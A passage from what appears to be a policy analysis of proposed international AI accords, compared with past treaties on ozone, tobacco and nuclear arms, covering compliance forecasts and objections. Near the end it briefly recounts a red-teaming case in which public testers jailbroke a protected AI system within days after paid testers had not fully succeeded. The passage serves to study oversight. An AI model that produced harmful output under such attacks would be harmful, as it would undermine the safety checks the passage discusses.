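| Cap on training | 20–50% | 10–30% | The United States and China exchange records of large training runs; chipmakers build in ways to measure use | Governments exempt military or "critical" training; outside developers match the best models during the cap |

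If China joined the cap and both governments enforced it, the range for high compliance would rise to perhaps 40 to 65 per cent. It would stay below the range for testing because a cap puts far more of developers' money at stake.

All three accords look more likely to be obeyed than to be effective. Developers could comply with a testing accord that required little more than they already do. Companies that complied with a security accord would still not stop outsiders from publishing similar models. A cap would change companies' behaviour the most if they obeyed it, but it could also shift development elsewhere.

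### Objections to the comparison

The seven cases are famous agreements that survived, so their success rate is probably higher than that of agreements in general. Finke reviews eight treaties or groups of treaties chosen for other reasons, most of them on weapons, and their record is less encouraging. In at least five, a party withdrew, gave notice of leaving or suspended its participation. For instance, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited nuclear weapons.

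The forecasts partly account for this because they apply only if an accord takes effect. The chance of reaching one needs a separate estimate, based on evidence other than these cases. If the chance of reaching an accord on a training cap were 10 per cent, the overall chance of a cap with high compliance would be 2 to 5 per cent.

Speed is a more fundamental difference. CFCs and cigarettes changed little while governments negotiated, but AI developers can release several models in the time it took to process one methyl bromide exemption. A fixed limit on computing power could quickly become outdated. Hatz lists AI's fast and uncertain development among the main objections to comparing it with nuclear technology.

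Rules that governments can update without a new treaty would help, as when the ozone treaty's parties brought deadlines forward. But updates require members to agree. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods by consensus. An AI accord would need majority votes or an expert body with power to change technical limits. Duties that do not depend on a particular technology, such as admitting inspectors, should also stay useful longer than numerical thresholds.

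Military demand is a harder problem for an AI accord. Armies had little need for CFC refrigerators or cigarette advertising, so banning them did not seem to threaten national security, but armed forces already use AI models and want better ones. Only nuclear exports and chemical weapons are close parallels, and in the nuclear case governments kept their own arsenals while restricting what companies could sell abroad.

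Rival powers have sometimes accepted limits on weapons they valued. Wasil and colleagues describe how the first START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors stay permanently at certain missile plants. Governments controlled those weapons and inspectors could count them, whereas the same AI model can serve both an army and an ordinary business. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders may not yet see AI that way. The objection is therefore strong against a training cap, and is one reason the cap scores 0 for its home regulator. It is weaker against testing, since an army also wants models that follow instructions.

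Developers could also game the conditions for lifting a limit. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting them whether or not that makes AI safer. If the limit expired on a fixed date, they could prepare to expand as soon as it ended. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents that made AI look dangerous.

A safety test can also make an AI system look safer than it is. In one example Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

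Finke proposes leaving the conditions open at first and giving a new organisation five years to write them, subject to the parties' approval. Developers would then have less time to tailor their models to a known test. Evaluators whom developers did not choose could reduce this tailoring further by changing the tests and keeping some of them secret, though governments would find secret tests harder to verify.

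Lobbyists could exploit the proposal in a different way. If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they can extend the limit by two years or end it, so a company that wants it to end only has to prevent agreement. Banks and cigarette makers both profited from delay. Keeping the limit in force until the parties agreed to change it would remove that incentive. But it would also make the accord harder to leave, and Finke warns that governments are more likely to break an agreement that gives them too little freedom.
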